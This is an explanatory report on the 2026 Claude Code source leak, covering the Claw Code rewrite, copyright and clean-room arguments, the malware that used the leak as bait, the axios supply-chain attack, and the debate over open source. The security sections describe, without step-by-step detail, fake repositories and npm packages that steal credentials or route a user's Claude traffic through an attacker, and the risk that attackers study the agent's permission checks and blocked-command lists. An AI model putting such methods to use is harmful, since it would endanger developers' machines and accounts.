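Most accounts of that morning rely on the repository's README, or introductory page, *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, published under the account name instructkr (2026). Jin wrote there that notifications woke him at 4 am and that his girlfriend in Korea was worried Anthropic might take legal action just because he had the code on his computer. So he "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published them before sunrise.

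He did this with oh-my-codex, a tool by the developer Yeachan Heo that organises the work of OpenAI's Codex. In one mode, several agents review code at the same time. In another, an agent keeps working and checking its results until the task is done. According to Jin, the tool ran the entire session, from "reading the original harness structure" to producing Python files with tests.

Some accounts of the rewrite were wrong. The wshoffner.dev post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* guessed that Jin had almost certainly used Claude and called the rewrite a "product demo" for Anthropic, though it was a better demonstration of OpenAI's products. The Natural 20 newsletter *Claude Code got cloned in 2 hours* said Jin started work when the takedown notices arrived, but the Python version was on GitHub by 16:33 UTC, hours before Anthropic sent its notice. Jenkins quoted Jin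 as saying that a gift of credit from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its Grok models also "greatly helped with the rewrite".

Jin almost immediately began another version in Rust, a language programmers choose for its speed and protection against memory errors. By the next day, Heo was presenting the Rust version as the main product. By 24 April, UltraWorkers, the group around Heo, was running the repository. A copy of the group's README from that day, *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, shows that Rust made up 95.6% of the code, although the text still described the project as "Python-first". UltraWorkers had also replaced Jin's story of the morning with one in which AI agents maintained the project and people only set its direction.

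### What the first version could do

Many reports described the Python version as a complete replacement for Claude Code. Kilo wrote that Jin had rewritten "the entire codebase", and *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026), by a lawyer at the US firm Dykema, said much the same.

The early README described something far smaller. One file held information about Claude Code's commands and another about its tools, but the README did not describe either file as making them work. A file called query_engine.py, which shares its name with a file in Claude Code, printed a summary of the rewrite's progress. Users could print lists of parts, run the tests and compare the project with the original. None of the commands in the instructions called a model or changed a user's code, so this version apparently could not fix even a simple bug.

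Live in the Future's *The Clean Room Doesn't Exist Anymore* called the rewrite a "structural skeleton", which is closer to the truth. Jin himself warned in the README that the Python code was "not yet a full runtime-equivalent replacement".

A later version did work as a coding agent. In early April, the blogger Jim L tried it alongside Claude Code on three tasks for the post *I Tested the Fastest-Growing GitHub Repo Ever*.

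| Task | Claw Code | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing check to a database query | Fixed it in 47 seconds | Fixed it in 30 seconds |
| Add a user setting across five files | Got four right and missed the test file | Got all five right |
| Separate the payment code from a 2,000-line program | Got stuck in a loop, then finished after three restarts | Finished about eight times faster |

In the last task, Claw Code kept trying to import a file that it had not yet written. It also crashed when several agents worked on a complex task, and it could not undo its own bad edits. In long sessions it cut off older text instead of summarising it, so it lost what the user had said earlier. Its main advantage was that it worked with models from different companies, including one running on the blogger's own computer.

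These results come from one little-known blogger, who reported one trial of each task. It is also unclear which version the blogger tested, because the post called it version 0.3 but the project had been drafting its notes for version 0.1.0 only days earlier. The pattern is still believable, because a simple loop that sends requests to a good model can fix a small bug, while long tasks depend more on the harness. Anthropic had spent over a year improving its own harness.

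### Fifty thousand stars in two hours

The README advertised Claw Code as the fastest repository in history to pass 50,000 stars, "in just 2 hours after publication". This is hard to reconcile with Jin's account of the morning. Jin was presumably in the United States, because Anthropic had not yet published the faulty package at 4 am in Korea. The sun had risen across the US mainland by about 14:00 UTC, so if he published the rewrite before sunrise, it should have had 50,000 stars by 16:00. At 16:33, チャエン counted fewer than 40,000.

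The two hours may have started later, perhaps when the project took a new name. EmberNoGlow noticed in *Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code (TS)* that it had changed its branding several times in half an hour. The same post reported more than 30,000 stars in 20 minutes, or 1,500 a minute, compared with about 420 a minute based on the README's figure.

Others claimed that the repository had reached 100,000 stars in a day. O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote?* called this "the fastest in history", and *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* (Gregg and Koustenis, 2026), by two lawyers at the US firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, repeated the claim. Two software directories, There's AI For That and legost.in, give later counts on pages titled *Claw Code*.

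| Time of the count | Stars | Forks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, 16:33 UTC | nearly 40,000 | 50,000 | チャエン |
| 2 April | 105,000 | not given | Kilo |
| "Within 48 hours" | over 136,000 | 102,000 | Natural 20 |
| About mid-April | 161,396 | 101,024 | There's An AI For That |
| 7 June | not given | 109,963 | legost.in |

Kilo's count supports 100,000 stars in about two days, though not necessarily in one day. Natural 20's figure is 31,000 higher for roughly the same time, so the newsletter may have used a later count. According to a reader's comment under Kilo's article, the number of forks hardly changed in the first half of April because somebody had locked the repository against new forks.

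GitHub has the complete records, and in August its blog described a different project, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, as the fastest-growing in GitHub's history (Cochran, 2026, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). Claw Code could still hold the narrower record for reaching 50,000 stars fastest, but the evidence for that is mostly the project's own announcement and articles that repeated it.

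Some outlets also wrote that people had "downloaded" the project when they had only starred it. Jenkins made a similar mistake by citing the 100,000 bookmarks as a measure of how widely people had mirrored it. Some of the stars may have been meant for Anthropic's code, which was in the repository before the rewrite.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the accounts that starred Claw Code, so it is unclear whether fake stars contributed to its fast growth. People do fake stars on GitHub. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024) describes a repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, whose code stole cryptocurrency. EmberNoGlow found Claw Code's discussion pages "quite spammy", but genuinely popular projects attract spam too. Technology sites covered the leak widely, so Claw Code could have grown quickly without fake stars.

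### A museum exhibit by August

Despite the excitement, Claw Code did not become a lasting competitor. By 1 August, UltraWorkers was describing the project in its README, *Claw Code*, as "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and referring visitors who wanted to get work done to two other harnesses, LazyCodex and Heo's Gajae-Code.

The program was still available, but users had to build it from source. They also had to pay for a model through an API key, since a Claude subscription would not work. The obvious installation command, "cargo install claw-code", fetched an abandoned package that printed a message about its new name, agent-code. The Python files that had made the project famous were now reference material and tools for checking the Rust version.

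Other developers also started rewriting Claude Code after the leak, as International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reported, but Jin's version got most of the attention, and the legal argument was mostly about it.

### Was it a clean-room rewrite?

Jin described the project as "a clean-room Python rewrite" that did not copy Anthropic's source. The law firm Reed Smith explains the term in *Clean room coding in the age of AI*. One team studies a program and describes what it does without including any of its code. A separate team that has never seen the original then writes a new program from that description. In 1984 Phoenix Technologies used this method to legally reproduce the start-up software of IBM's personal computer.

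| In a clean room | In Jin's account |
|---|---|
| One team studies the original and describes its functions | Codex agents began by reading the structure of the original |
| Other people, who have never seen it, write the new code | The same AI-run session produced the Python code |
| The writers have no access to the original | Jin had the leaked code on his computer |
| The new program follows the written description | A "parity audit" compared the rewrite with a copy of the original |

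By this definition, Claw Code was not a clean-room rewrite. The parity audit is especially awkward for Jin, because it was designed to measure how closely the new project matched the leaked one. Gregg and Koustenis reached the same conclusion because they thought it made no difference whether Jin had personally read the leaked code, since the AI that wrote the new version had been given it. No court has decided whether the same AI can both read the original code and write the new version in a clean-room rewrite.

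The project nevertheless kept using the term. Yeachan Heo's 1 April edit of *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026) included a note that "Legal framing must stay explicit that this is a clean-room Rust implementation" and not a direct port. The README below the note called the project a "Rust port". It also listed "cleanroom passes", which consisted of tidying up names and branding, testing, and preparing a release, none of which keeps programmers away from the original code.

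That version of the README also replaced "Claude Code" with "Claw Code" inside a quotation from the Wall Street Journal, which made it appear that Jin had used 25 billion tokens of Claw Code the year before it existed.

Another AI rewrite earlier in 2026 came closer to the traditional method. A developer used Claude to replace chardet, a Python library, in about five days. He wrote a design document, began with an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old source. Less than 1.3% of the new code matched the old, according to Reed Smith. It is still unclear whether that rewrite was independent, because Claude had been trained on chardet. Jin's process was much less separate from the original, and nobody has published a similar comparison for Claw Code.

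Failing to use a clean room is not itself illegal. Gregg and Koustenis explain that the method is used to gather evidence that programmers created something independently. To win a copyright case, Anthropic would have to prove that Jin copied from its code and that the result was substantially similar to the parts copyright protects. Jin's README would make the copying easier to prove, so most of the argument would be about similarity.

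### Ideas, expression and translation

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. For example, any competitor can use Claude Code's rule of giving up after three failed attempts to summarise a conversation, but the specific code that implements that rule may be protected.

Freire argued that a Python version of Claude Code could be a derivative work, despite the change of programming language, if it kept enough of Anthropic's protected expression. Under US law, the copyright owner controls who may make derivative works, which include translations. A French translation of an English novel may share hardly any words with it, but the translator still needs permission because the story, characters and scenes are the novelist's expression.

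Copying is harder to judge in programs than in novels because so much of a program's structure exists to make it work. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US appeals court broke programs down into levels, from their overall purpose to individual lines of code. It removed ideas, practical necessities and material that was already free to use, then compared what was left. Altai had earlier used code that an employee copied from Computer Associates. The company locked that code away and had programmers who had not worked on it write a replacement, which the court found did not infringe.

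According to Jin's README, the rewrite closely followed the original's top-level files, the names of its main parts, and its lists of commands and tools. Anthropic could argue that this arrangement was creative work by its programmers. Jin could answer that names and lists of functions show little about how the program was written, and cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Google's reuse of Java's programming interfaces was fair use.

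The early Python version probably gave Anthropic a weak case, because it contained so little of what made Claude Code work. The later Rust version is harder to judge. It did much more, so there was more to compare, but its developers may also have written more of it independently. Jenkins quoted the project's claim that independent audits had found none of Anthropic's source code in it. That would be evidence that nobody had pasted in whole files, but a close translation could pass a search for matching lines.

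The people most confident that Anthropic could do nothing about the rewrite were not lawyers. Natural 20 claimed that a takedown notice "cannot touch" it, and wshoffner.dev agreed. International Business Times UK reported that Gergely Orosz, who had criticised the takedowns, wrote on X that the rewrite violated no copyright. He was more careful on LinkedIn, where he said that rewriting the code in Python "probably means copyright doesn't apply".

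The lawyers disagreed about the strength of Anthropic's case. Jenkins thought Claw Code was probably a derivative work, partly because an AI had written it and it likely lacked originality. That reason is unconvincing, since unoriginal code is not derivative unless it takes something from an earlier work. Freire thought Anthropic could send a takedown notice if it could show that the rewrite used protected expression, but expected this to be harder than getting exact copies removed. Gregg and Koustenis pointed out that the rewrite might not infringe if it contained no protected expression, even though the AI had seen the source.

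Freire also doubted that fair use would protect a close rewrite, because Anthropic had never meant to publish the code and a free alternative could take customers from Claude Code. Jin's supporters could reply that Anthropic had put the source on npm itself and that Claw Code was a free research project, although its README asked for sponsors.

Anthropic might also have had a trade secret claim. A company can sue someone who wrongly obtains or uses its trade secrets, even if that person's code looks nothing like the company's. But the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and Anthropic had published this code in a routine update. According to wshoffner.dev, the Mythos leak a few days earlier would make it even harder for Anthropic to show it had taken such steps. Gregg and Koustenis were less certain, because courts would also consider Anthropic's other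 precautions and how quickly it responded.

### Can anyone own code that an AI wrote?

Anthropic's copyright case had another weakness because, by the company's own account, Claude had written about 90% of Claude Code. Some developers concluded that Anthropic had no copyright to enforce.

Under current US law, only people can be authors. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 29 January 2025 that copyright can protect the output of an AI only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. A person's own writing can qualify if it is still visible in the output, and so can creative changes or arrangements. Giving the AI instructions is not enough because, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control", according to the report as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*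 (2025).

The courts have so far supported the basic rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his AI system as the author. A federal appeals court rejected the application in March 2025 because copyright law treats machines as tools and assumes that authors are human, according to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court also rejected Thaler's argument that the AI had made the picture for him as an employee would. Anthropic therefore could not claim whatever Claude wrote by itself under the rule that employers own their employees' work.

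On 2 March 2026, four weeks before the leak, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* reported. This left the decision in place but set no Supreme Court precedent. Because Thaler had named no human author, the case did not settle how much a person must contribute when working with an AI.

Another case may answer that question. Jason Allen made a prizewinning picture by generating an image with Midjourney and altering it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026) argues that the Midjourney image could not be copyrighted and remained in the finished picture. Allen argued that the Office had applied the wrong standard. The case was undecided on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

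For Claude Code, the result would depend on what Anthropic's programmers did with Claude's output. Anthropic probably has no copyright in a function that a programmer accepted unchanged, but any parts the programmer rewrote could be protected. Creative choices about which pieces to keep and how to organise them could also be protected. Freire therefore warned that 90% AI-written code does not mean "0% copyright".

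wshoffner.dev disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's people had contributed only the design, which copyright does not protect, while Claude had written the code, which it otherwise would. This is a good argument about features that a programmer merely described to Claude. But it goes too far as a judgement on the whole program, because the Copyright Office accepts that arranging or changing an AI's output can be creative.

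The problem is more serious for a case against Claw Code than for one against exact copies. Anyone who copied all 512,000 lines also copied whatever human-written parts they contained. A rewrite might have kept only the general design and the AI-written parts, neither of which Anthropic could claim. To sue over Claw Code, Anthropic would need to identify expression its staff had written and show that it was still present after the translation into Python or Rust.

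The rule also affects Claw Code's developers, who may have little copyright in the project because Codex wrote much of it. The project's MIT licence lets people reuse the code on a few conditions, but the developers cannot license rights they do not own. If the code contains Anthropic's protected expression, the licence does not give anyone permission to use that expression.

### Why Anthropic left it alone

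Anthropic does not appear to have acted against Claw Code, and nobody had filed a lawsuit over the rewrite by 8 April, according to Gregg and Koustenis. The repository was still online in August. Some people speculated about the temporary lock on new forks, but no public evidence connects it to Anthropic. By 24 April, the project's description included the words "finally unlocked".

Anthropic has not explained its decision. It may have doubted it would win, especially while most of the project was an outline. A lawsuit would also have drawn attention to how much of Claude Code an AI had written. If a court had then ruled that Anthropic owned little of it, competitors could have copied the leaked code with much less fear. By August, Claw Code's own maintainers were telling people to use something else, so Anthropic had even less reason to take that risk.

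## Malicious software aimed at people looking for the code

About 13 hours after Shou's post, somebody uploaded password-stealing malware to GitHub, presenting it as the leaked Claude Code. Developers also worried about five suspicious npm packages, which were probably harmless. Many articles included a warning about axios, a popular package that attackers had compromised that morning, although the attack was unrelated to the leak.

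### The five empty packages

People who tried to compile the leaked code found parts missing, because it relied on internal Anthropic packages that had never been on npm. If they then tried to install those packages by name, npm would download whatever somebody had published under those names.

A user called pacifier136 had already published packages under five of the names. The security researcher Clément Dumas warned on X that the packages were empty for now, but that their owner could add malicious code after people installed them. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the account used a disposable email address. Dumas asked npm to remove the packages and linked to safe substitutes. Someone replying to him suggested settings that refuse any package less than seven days old, which gives others time to spot a problem.

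The Hacker News (2026) warned that attackers were behind five packages, but this was probably a false alarm. On 3 April it added to its article that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the five names itself to keep attackers from using them. The article still contained the original warning.

The registry data in DepScope's *color-diff-napi* (2026), a directory page for one of the five packages, fits the newer explanation. The package has 13 maintainers, which would be strange for a throwaway account, and its description is "This package name has been reserved." Its only version dates from 15:09 UTC on 31 March, less than seven hours after Shou's post. It is unclear whether pacifier136 acted for Anthropic or the company took over the names later. Nobody appears to have found malware in any of the packages.

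DepScope also showed 2,037 downloads a week for this empty package. Many were probably automated, but an attacker who registered the name first could have reached a fair number of computers.

### The fake download

The malware was in a GitHub repository called leaked-claude-code. Its introductory page claimed that the owner had rebuilt Anthropic's source into a working program with "unlocked" business features and no message limits. This was tempting when customers were already complaining about Claude Code's usage limits. The security company Zscaler found the repository near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code".

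The file contained a Windows program that installed two pieces of malware. Vidar steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the tokens that keep people logged in to websites. GhostSocks lets criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) covered Zscaler's findings on 3 April. Days later, Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) reported a third, PureLog Stealer, which steals much the same data as Vidar.

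The attackers could act so quickly because they already had the malware. Trend Micro wrote that they needed the hype around the leak, not the source code itself. The company linked the malware to a campaign, probably run by the same people, that had been using the names of more than 25 products since February. These included GitHub Copilot, trading bots and a YouTube downloader. A fake download of Claude Opus 4.6 had appeared even before the leak.

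The campaign would presumably have continued with other bait if the code had not leaked. The Hacker News noted that in March the security company Huntress had found the same two pieces of malware in fake installers for the AI agent OpenClaw.

On 7 April the fake repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, and Trend Micro counted 533 downloads of the current file. The total is unknown because the attackers had replaced earlier versions, whose download counts were lost. Some of the 533 downloads may have been by security researchers or by people who never opened the file. Neither Trend Micro nor Zscaler identified a confirmed victim. GitHub had blocked the account that first hosted the repository, but another account with almost the same name was still offering the download.

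Trend Micro also searched for other fakes and found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak. It confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The second was a copy of the first under a different account, and its download button did nothing when Zscaler examined it. The search covered only a small part of what was on GitHub, where the leaked code had tens of thousands of forks, so it does not show that the rest were safe.

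Both companies used their reports to advertise products that block this malware. But they also published digital fingerprints of the files or the addresses the malware contacted, which other researchers could check. Zscaler advised people not to download or run code from any repository presented as the leak.

### Fakes that worked

Another fake was a working copy of Claude Code built from the leaked source. Somebody published it on npm on 1 April under the name heibai, numbered 2.1.88 like Anthropic's own release. According to Xygeni's *FauxCode When Your Reverse-Engineered Claude Code Quietly Routes Through the Attacker*, the package asked users for a phone number and password, sent both to the attacker and routed their Claude requests through the attacker's server.

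SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) had warned that attackers could build more effective malware if they could imitate Claude Code's appearance and behaviour more closely. Somebody using heibai could have kept writing code with it, whereas a fake that does nothing soon makes people suspicious.

Xygeni made a similar accusation about claude-code-best, another package built from the leaked source, with versions from April and May. Xygeni believed the publisher could read users' conversations with Claude and steal their access keys.

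The evidence for this is weaker. Xygeni itself reports that the part of the program in question stays inactive unless somebody changes a setting, and that its default address is Anthropic's server. Xygeni did not show that anyone had used this part to spy on users, or compare it with the leaked source to rule out that Anthropic had written it.

Xygeni named no victims of either package. About a month after The Hacker News published its update, Xygeni's post still attributed the five reserved npm names to attackers.

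### The axios attack

The attack on axios did far more measurable harm. Programmers use axios to send requests over the internet from JavaScript programs, and download it about 100 million times a week. Attackers tricked its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, into installing malware and took over the account that publishes the package. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) relays Saayman's description of the deception, which involved a false identity, a fake Slack workspace and a video meeting.

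The attackers then published two malicious versions of axios, at 00:21 and 01:00 UTC on 31 March. Both gave them remote control of Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Google's report *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz et al., 2026) attributed the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea and motivated mainly by money. Google said the attack ended at 03:20 UTC, while Trend Micro reported that npm removed the malicious versions at about 03:30.

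Anyone whose computer downloaded a new copy of axios during those three hours was at risk, even if another package had requested it. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that at least 135 of the computers the company monitored contacted the attackers' servers. eSentire found 19 affected customers, mainly software companies. Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* reports that axios is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments and that the malicious code ran in 3% of affected environments. The security companies mostly counted what they could see, so the total was probably much higher.

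The Hacker News warned that people who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm during those hours might have received the malicious version of axios. It advised them to go back to a safe version and replace their passwords and access keys. TechSpot also raised the two incidents together as a concern for teams relying on Claude Code, and Zscaler called the timing "a perfect storm" for anyone updating it that day.

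The confusion was understandable because both incidents involved npm on the same day and the leaked source showed that Claude Code uses axios. In *The 65 Open Source Packages That Power Claude Code*, Tianzhou counted at least 57 places where the code imports it.

But Byte Dimensions' blog post *The Claude Code Leak* pointed out that the published program already includes its outside libraries, so installing Claude Code does not make npm fetch axios separately. Anthropic had also built version 2.1.88 more than two hours before the first malicious axios release appeared, so 2.1.88 could not have contained it.

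| What somebody did between 00:21 and about 03:30 UTC | Exposed to the malicious axios? |
|---|---|
| Installed or updated only Claude Code | Almost certainly not |
| Used Claude Code without updating it | Only if Claude installed packages for a project |
| Installed a project that accepted the newest axios | Yes |
| Installed a project fixed to an older, safe version | No |

The attack was also over before most people had heard of the leak. Shou posted almost five hours after npm removed the malicious versions, so people who then downloaded the source and tried to compile it could no longer get those versions from npm.

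Tianzhou thought the remaining risk was to Anthropic, whose build systems might have fetched axios during the attack. There is no public evidence that they did, and the company did not publish another version of Claude Code until about 20 hours after npm removed the malicious versions of axios.

The warnings may still have helped some developers, because people who update Claude Code often update other packages at the same time. But readers who had installed only Claude Code got alarming advice they almost certainly did not need.

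### Did the leak make Claude Code less safe?

A flaw in Claude Code can be especially dangerous because it runs commands on the user's computer. Trend Micro worried that attackers could now see how the tool asks for permission, where it restricts commands and how its safety instructions are worded, and so could look for gaps instead of guessing.

The AI security company Straiker agreed that the leak helped attackers, but noted that the compressed version already contained the program's lists of blocked commands. In its view, the readable source only made those lists much easier to extract.

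Backslash Security expected the problem to last, since Anthropic could not easily rewrite so much code. It also suggested that attackers could switch on hidden features to get more permissions. This second claim is less convincing, because changing a setting in their own copy of Claude Code would not by itself give attackers access to anyone else's computer.

Kilo, which sells an open-source competitor, countered that "code that anyone can read is code that anyone can audit". It pointed out that Straiker had suggested fixes as well as listing possible weaknesses. But Kilo acknowledged that an open-source project gets outside review while people are building it, whereas a leaked program gets it all at once, when its design is much harder to change.

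Vidoc Security used the leak in the way Kilo had in mind. After reading the source, its reviewer concluded that Claude Code had real protections around what the agent could do, but was much weaker at judging whether its own code was secure. This is useful to customers and would have been harder to establish from the compressed program.

An attacker who found a flaw in the leaked code could exploit it at once, while an outside researcher had to report it and wait for Anthropic to fix it. The leak therefore probably made Claude Code somewhat less safe at first. Anthropic released new versions almost daily, which allowed quick fixes and gradually made the leaked code outdated, so the danger should have shrunk over time.

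Within days of the leak, somebody publicly reported a critical vulnerability in Claude Code. Trend Micro took this as early evidence of the danger and as proof that people were actively analysing the leaked code. But the timing alone does not show that whoever found the flaw used the leak, and the report does not show that anyone used the flaw in an attack.

WatchGuard's *Claude Code’s Accidental Source Leak Shows How Fast Attackers Exploit Curiosity* says the more immediate risk came from criminals exploiting the attention. The known cases support this. The fake download needed only Claude Code's name, and heibai used the source to make a convincing copy rather than to break into Anthropic's version.

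### Later attacks

Nobody appears to have traced an attack to a flaw found by reading the leaked source. The clearest case of an attack that used the source at all is heibai.

Later attacks also involved Claude Code or Anthropic's name. On 4 August a worm, a program that spreads by itself, published 2,234 poisoned versions of 444 npm packages, according to SafeDep's *keyv and cacheable npm compromise*. In one project, the attacker also abused Claude Code's hooks, which run commands automatically. Attackers did not need the leak to learn about hooks, because Zscaler listed them among the features involved in already known vulnerabilities.

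OSV's *MAL-2026-6551* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes another npm package that imitated an internal Anthropic name and could steal passwords and access keys. Its creator labeled it a proof of concept, a demonstration that such an attack would work. The creator could have taken the name from the leaked code, but there is no public evidence of this.

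## Whether Claude Code should be open source

OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, let people sign in with a Claude subscription and use Anthropic's models through its own harness. Twelve days before the leak, Anthropic made legal demands to stop this. Developers were still arguing about the demands when Claude Code's source appeared, and some then asked why Anthropic kept the code private at all.

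### What OpenCode and Anthropic wanted

Anthropic charges Claude subscribers a flat monthly fee of up to $200, while developers who connect their own software with an API key pay for every token. For heavy users the subscription is far cheaper. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account of the dispute, estimates that a $200 subscriber running agents non-stop in an outside tool could use $1,000 to $5,800 worth of tokens.

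OpenCode let its users pay the subscription price by making its requests look as if they came from Claude Code. On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began rejecting such requests without warning. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said that outside harnesses caused bugs Anthropic could not diagnose. Hacker News users thought the real reason was money. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic controls how fast customers eat, and outside tools let them eat faster.

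OpenCode's supporters wanted their paid subscriptions to work in any tool they chose. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". The developer banteg thought it was "the gentlest it could've been", since Anthropic could have closed people's accounts or billed them at the higher price. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that it would work with OpenAI so that Codex subscribers could use their plans in OpenCode.

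Anthropic's legal demands followed on 19 March. Raad then accepted a change to OpenCode titled "anthropic legal requests", which removed the Claude sign-in and the label that had disguised OpenCode's requests. According to *Why Anthropic Sent a Legal Request to OpenCode* (Bob, 2026), a post that promotes another rival agent, gptme, the change drew 540 thumbs-down and 18 thumbs-up and was the top post on Hacker News by the next day. Anthropic still allowed outside tools to use Claude with an API key.

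The leak showed how Anthropic could enforce the rule. Alex Kim found that Claude Code could attach a computed code to each request so the server could check that it came from the genuine program. Kim called this "basically DRM for API calls" (DRM is the technology that stops people from copying films), but doubted that it would delay a determined developer for long. Publishing the source would make the check easier to imitate, which gives Anthropic one reason to keep the source private.

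But a company can publish its harness and still restrict its subscriptions. Google's own coding tool was open source when, in February, the company blocked subscribers who were using its Gemini models through the agent OpenClaw. Making Claude Code open source would therefore not have given OpenCode's users what they wanted.

Anthropic partly relented in May. From 15 June, subscribers would get between $20 and $200 a month in credit for using Claude in other tools, charged at the full API price. The developer Theo Browne estimated that this was still a 25-fold price increase for such use.

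### Could outsiders have fixed the token drain?

Browne, one of the people whose harmless forks GitHub had removed, made the best-known argument for open-sourcing the code. According to Kilo, Browne called keeping it closed "the biggest fumble in the AI era". Browne argued that caching bugs were silently costing users 10 to 20 times more in tokens, and that outsiders could easily have found and fixed them if the code had been on GitHub.

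A caching bug can be expensive because reusing stored text costs 10% of the normal price, while storing it costs 125%. Suppose a user adds a 1,000-token message to a 100,000-token conversation. The table gives the cost of that request in tokens at the normal price.

| Part of the request | Cache works | Cache fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation, 100,000 tokens | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| New message, 1,000 tokens | 1,250 | 1,250 |
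| Total | 11,250 | 126,250 |

The failed request costs about 11 times as much, so the lower end of Browne's range is plausible. At these prices, a cache failure can multiply the cost of the text sent to Claude by at most 12.5, so the upper end, a 20-fold increase, would need another cause as well, such as repeated requests. The whole bill would rise by a smaller factor because Claude's answers cost the same either way, and by less still if the bug were intermittent.

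The Reddit user who patched Claude Code with Codex called the bug "the root cause of the insane token drain", while Anthropic's developer put its effect at less than 1%. Both could have accurately described what they saw if the bug was severe in a few people's sessions but rare across all of them. The patch shows that an outsider with the source could find a real fault within a day, but it doesn't show that this fault caused most of the complaints.

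Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on 23 April, after weeks in which it had implied that users were largely to blame. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, listed three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to make Claude Code respond faster.
- On 26 March it released a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning during a session, which also used up customers' allowances too fast.
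- On 16 April it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, which made its code worse.

Anthropic had dealt with all three by 20 April, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. The second change confirms that a fault in the product was using up allowances. It probably disrupted caching too, because deleting part of a conversation leaves text that no longer matches the server's stored copy. But Nolan reported no figure for the extra usage, so Browne's multiple remains unconfirmed.

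The dates also raise a problem for Browne's argument. Anthropic released the bug four days before it built version 2.1.88, so the leaked code presumably contained it. Thousands of developers then had the source while the complaints continued, but half a million lines is a lot to search, even with AI help, and it is not clear that any of them identified this bug before Anthropic did.

Openness might have helped more with the argument over who was to blame. With a public record of changes, customers could have seen when Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting or added the 25-word limit, and tested the effect themselves. Instead, many felt the company was "gaslighting" them.

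Kilo, which has its own open-source tool to promote, argued that people should be able to read every line of an agent that has access to their code, passwords and personal data. This is reasonable to ask of a program that can run commands on its own.

### What Anthropic had to lose

The usual argument for keeping the code secret was that the leak had given away Anthropic's product plans. As Kim put it, "The code can be refactored. The strategic surprise can't be un-leaked." This is an argument against leaks more than against open source, because a company that publishes its code deliberately can leave out unfinished features until it is ready to announce them.

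Preventing distillation is a better reason for secrecy. Kim thought anyone serious about copying Claude could get around Anthropic's decoy tools after about an hour with the source. If the code were public, Anthropic would have to rely more on defences that run on its own servers. Those defences would matter anyway, because distillation uses Claude's answers, which competitors can record even if the harness is private.

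Open-sourcing Claude Code would also let Anthropic's rivals learn from its engineering for free. eWeek argued that a company that opens its harness is betting on its model, its speed and its ability to reach customers, while one that keeps the harness closed is treating it as part of the "crown jewels".

How much the harness is worth depends on the task. *Harness Engineering*, the 2026 comparison of eleven coding agents, includes Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is about 100 lines long. Its developers reported that it solved at least 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, while the figure for Claude Code was 72.7%. These results suggest that a competitor with a good model can fix many bugs without half a million lines of code, though they don't show that the smaller program is better, because they came from different models and dates. Most of the extra code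 in the large agents is for safety, recovery from errors, cost control and convenience, which paying customers notice but benchmarks hardly measure.

### Are Codex and Gemini CLI comparable?

Some Hacker News users played down the leak because two of Claude Code's main competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, were already open source. Kim objected that those companies had released only a toolkit, not "the full internal wiring of their flagship product".

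That is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had published. According to eWeek, the company trained a version of GPT-5 for the open-source agent that powers its Codex command-line tool. *Harness Engineering* examined the July 2026 code, which came to about 1.1 million lines, more than twice the size of the Claude Code leak. It included the agent's memory, its rules for approving commands and the barriers that isolate those commands from the rest of the computer. Anyone could read how the tool worked, although OpenAI kept its models private and had opened only parts of its wider coding business.

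Codex grew even though its code was public. OpenAI reported 4 million active Codex users in April, according to Nolan. Openness may not have caused that growth, since OpenAI could also promote Codex through its popular chatbot, but the figure weakens the claim that a company must hide its harness to compete.

Google's example became less useful to supporters of openness as the year went on. In May, when Gemini CLI had about 105,000 stars on GitHub, Google announced that it would move users to Antigravity CLI, a new closed-source tool. On 18 June Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to ordinary consumers, though some business customers kept access. The old code remained available, but people who had chosen Gemini CLI because they could inspect it had to accept a closed replacement or use another tool.

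### What other people learned from the code

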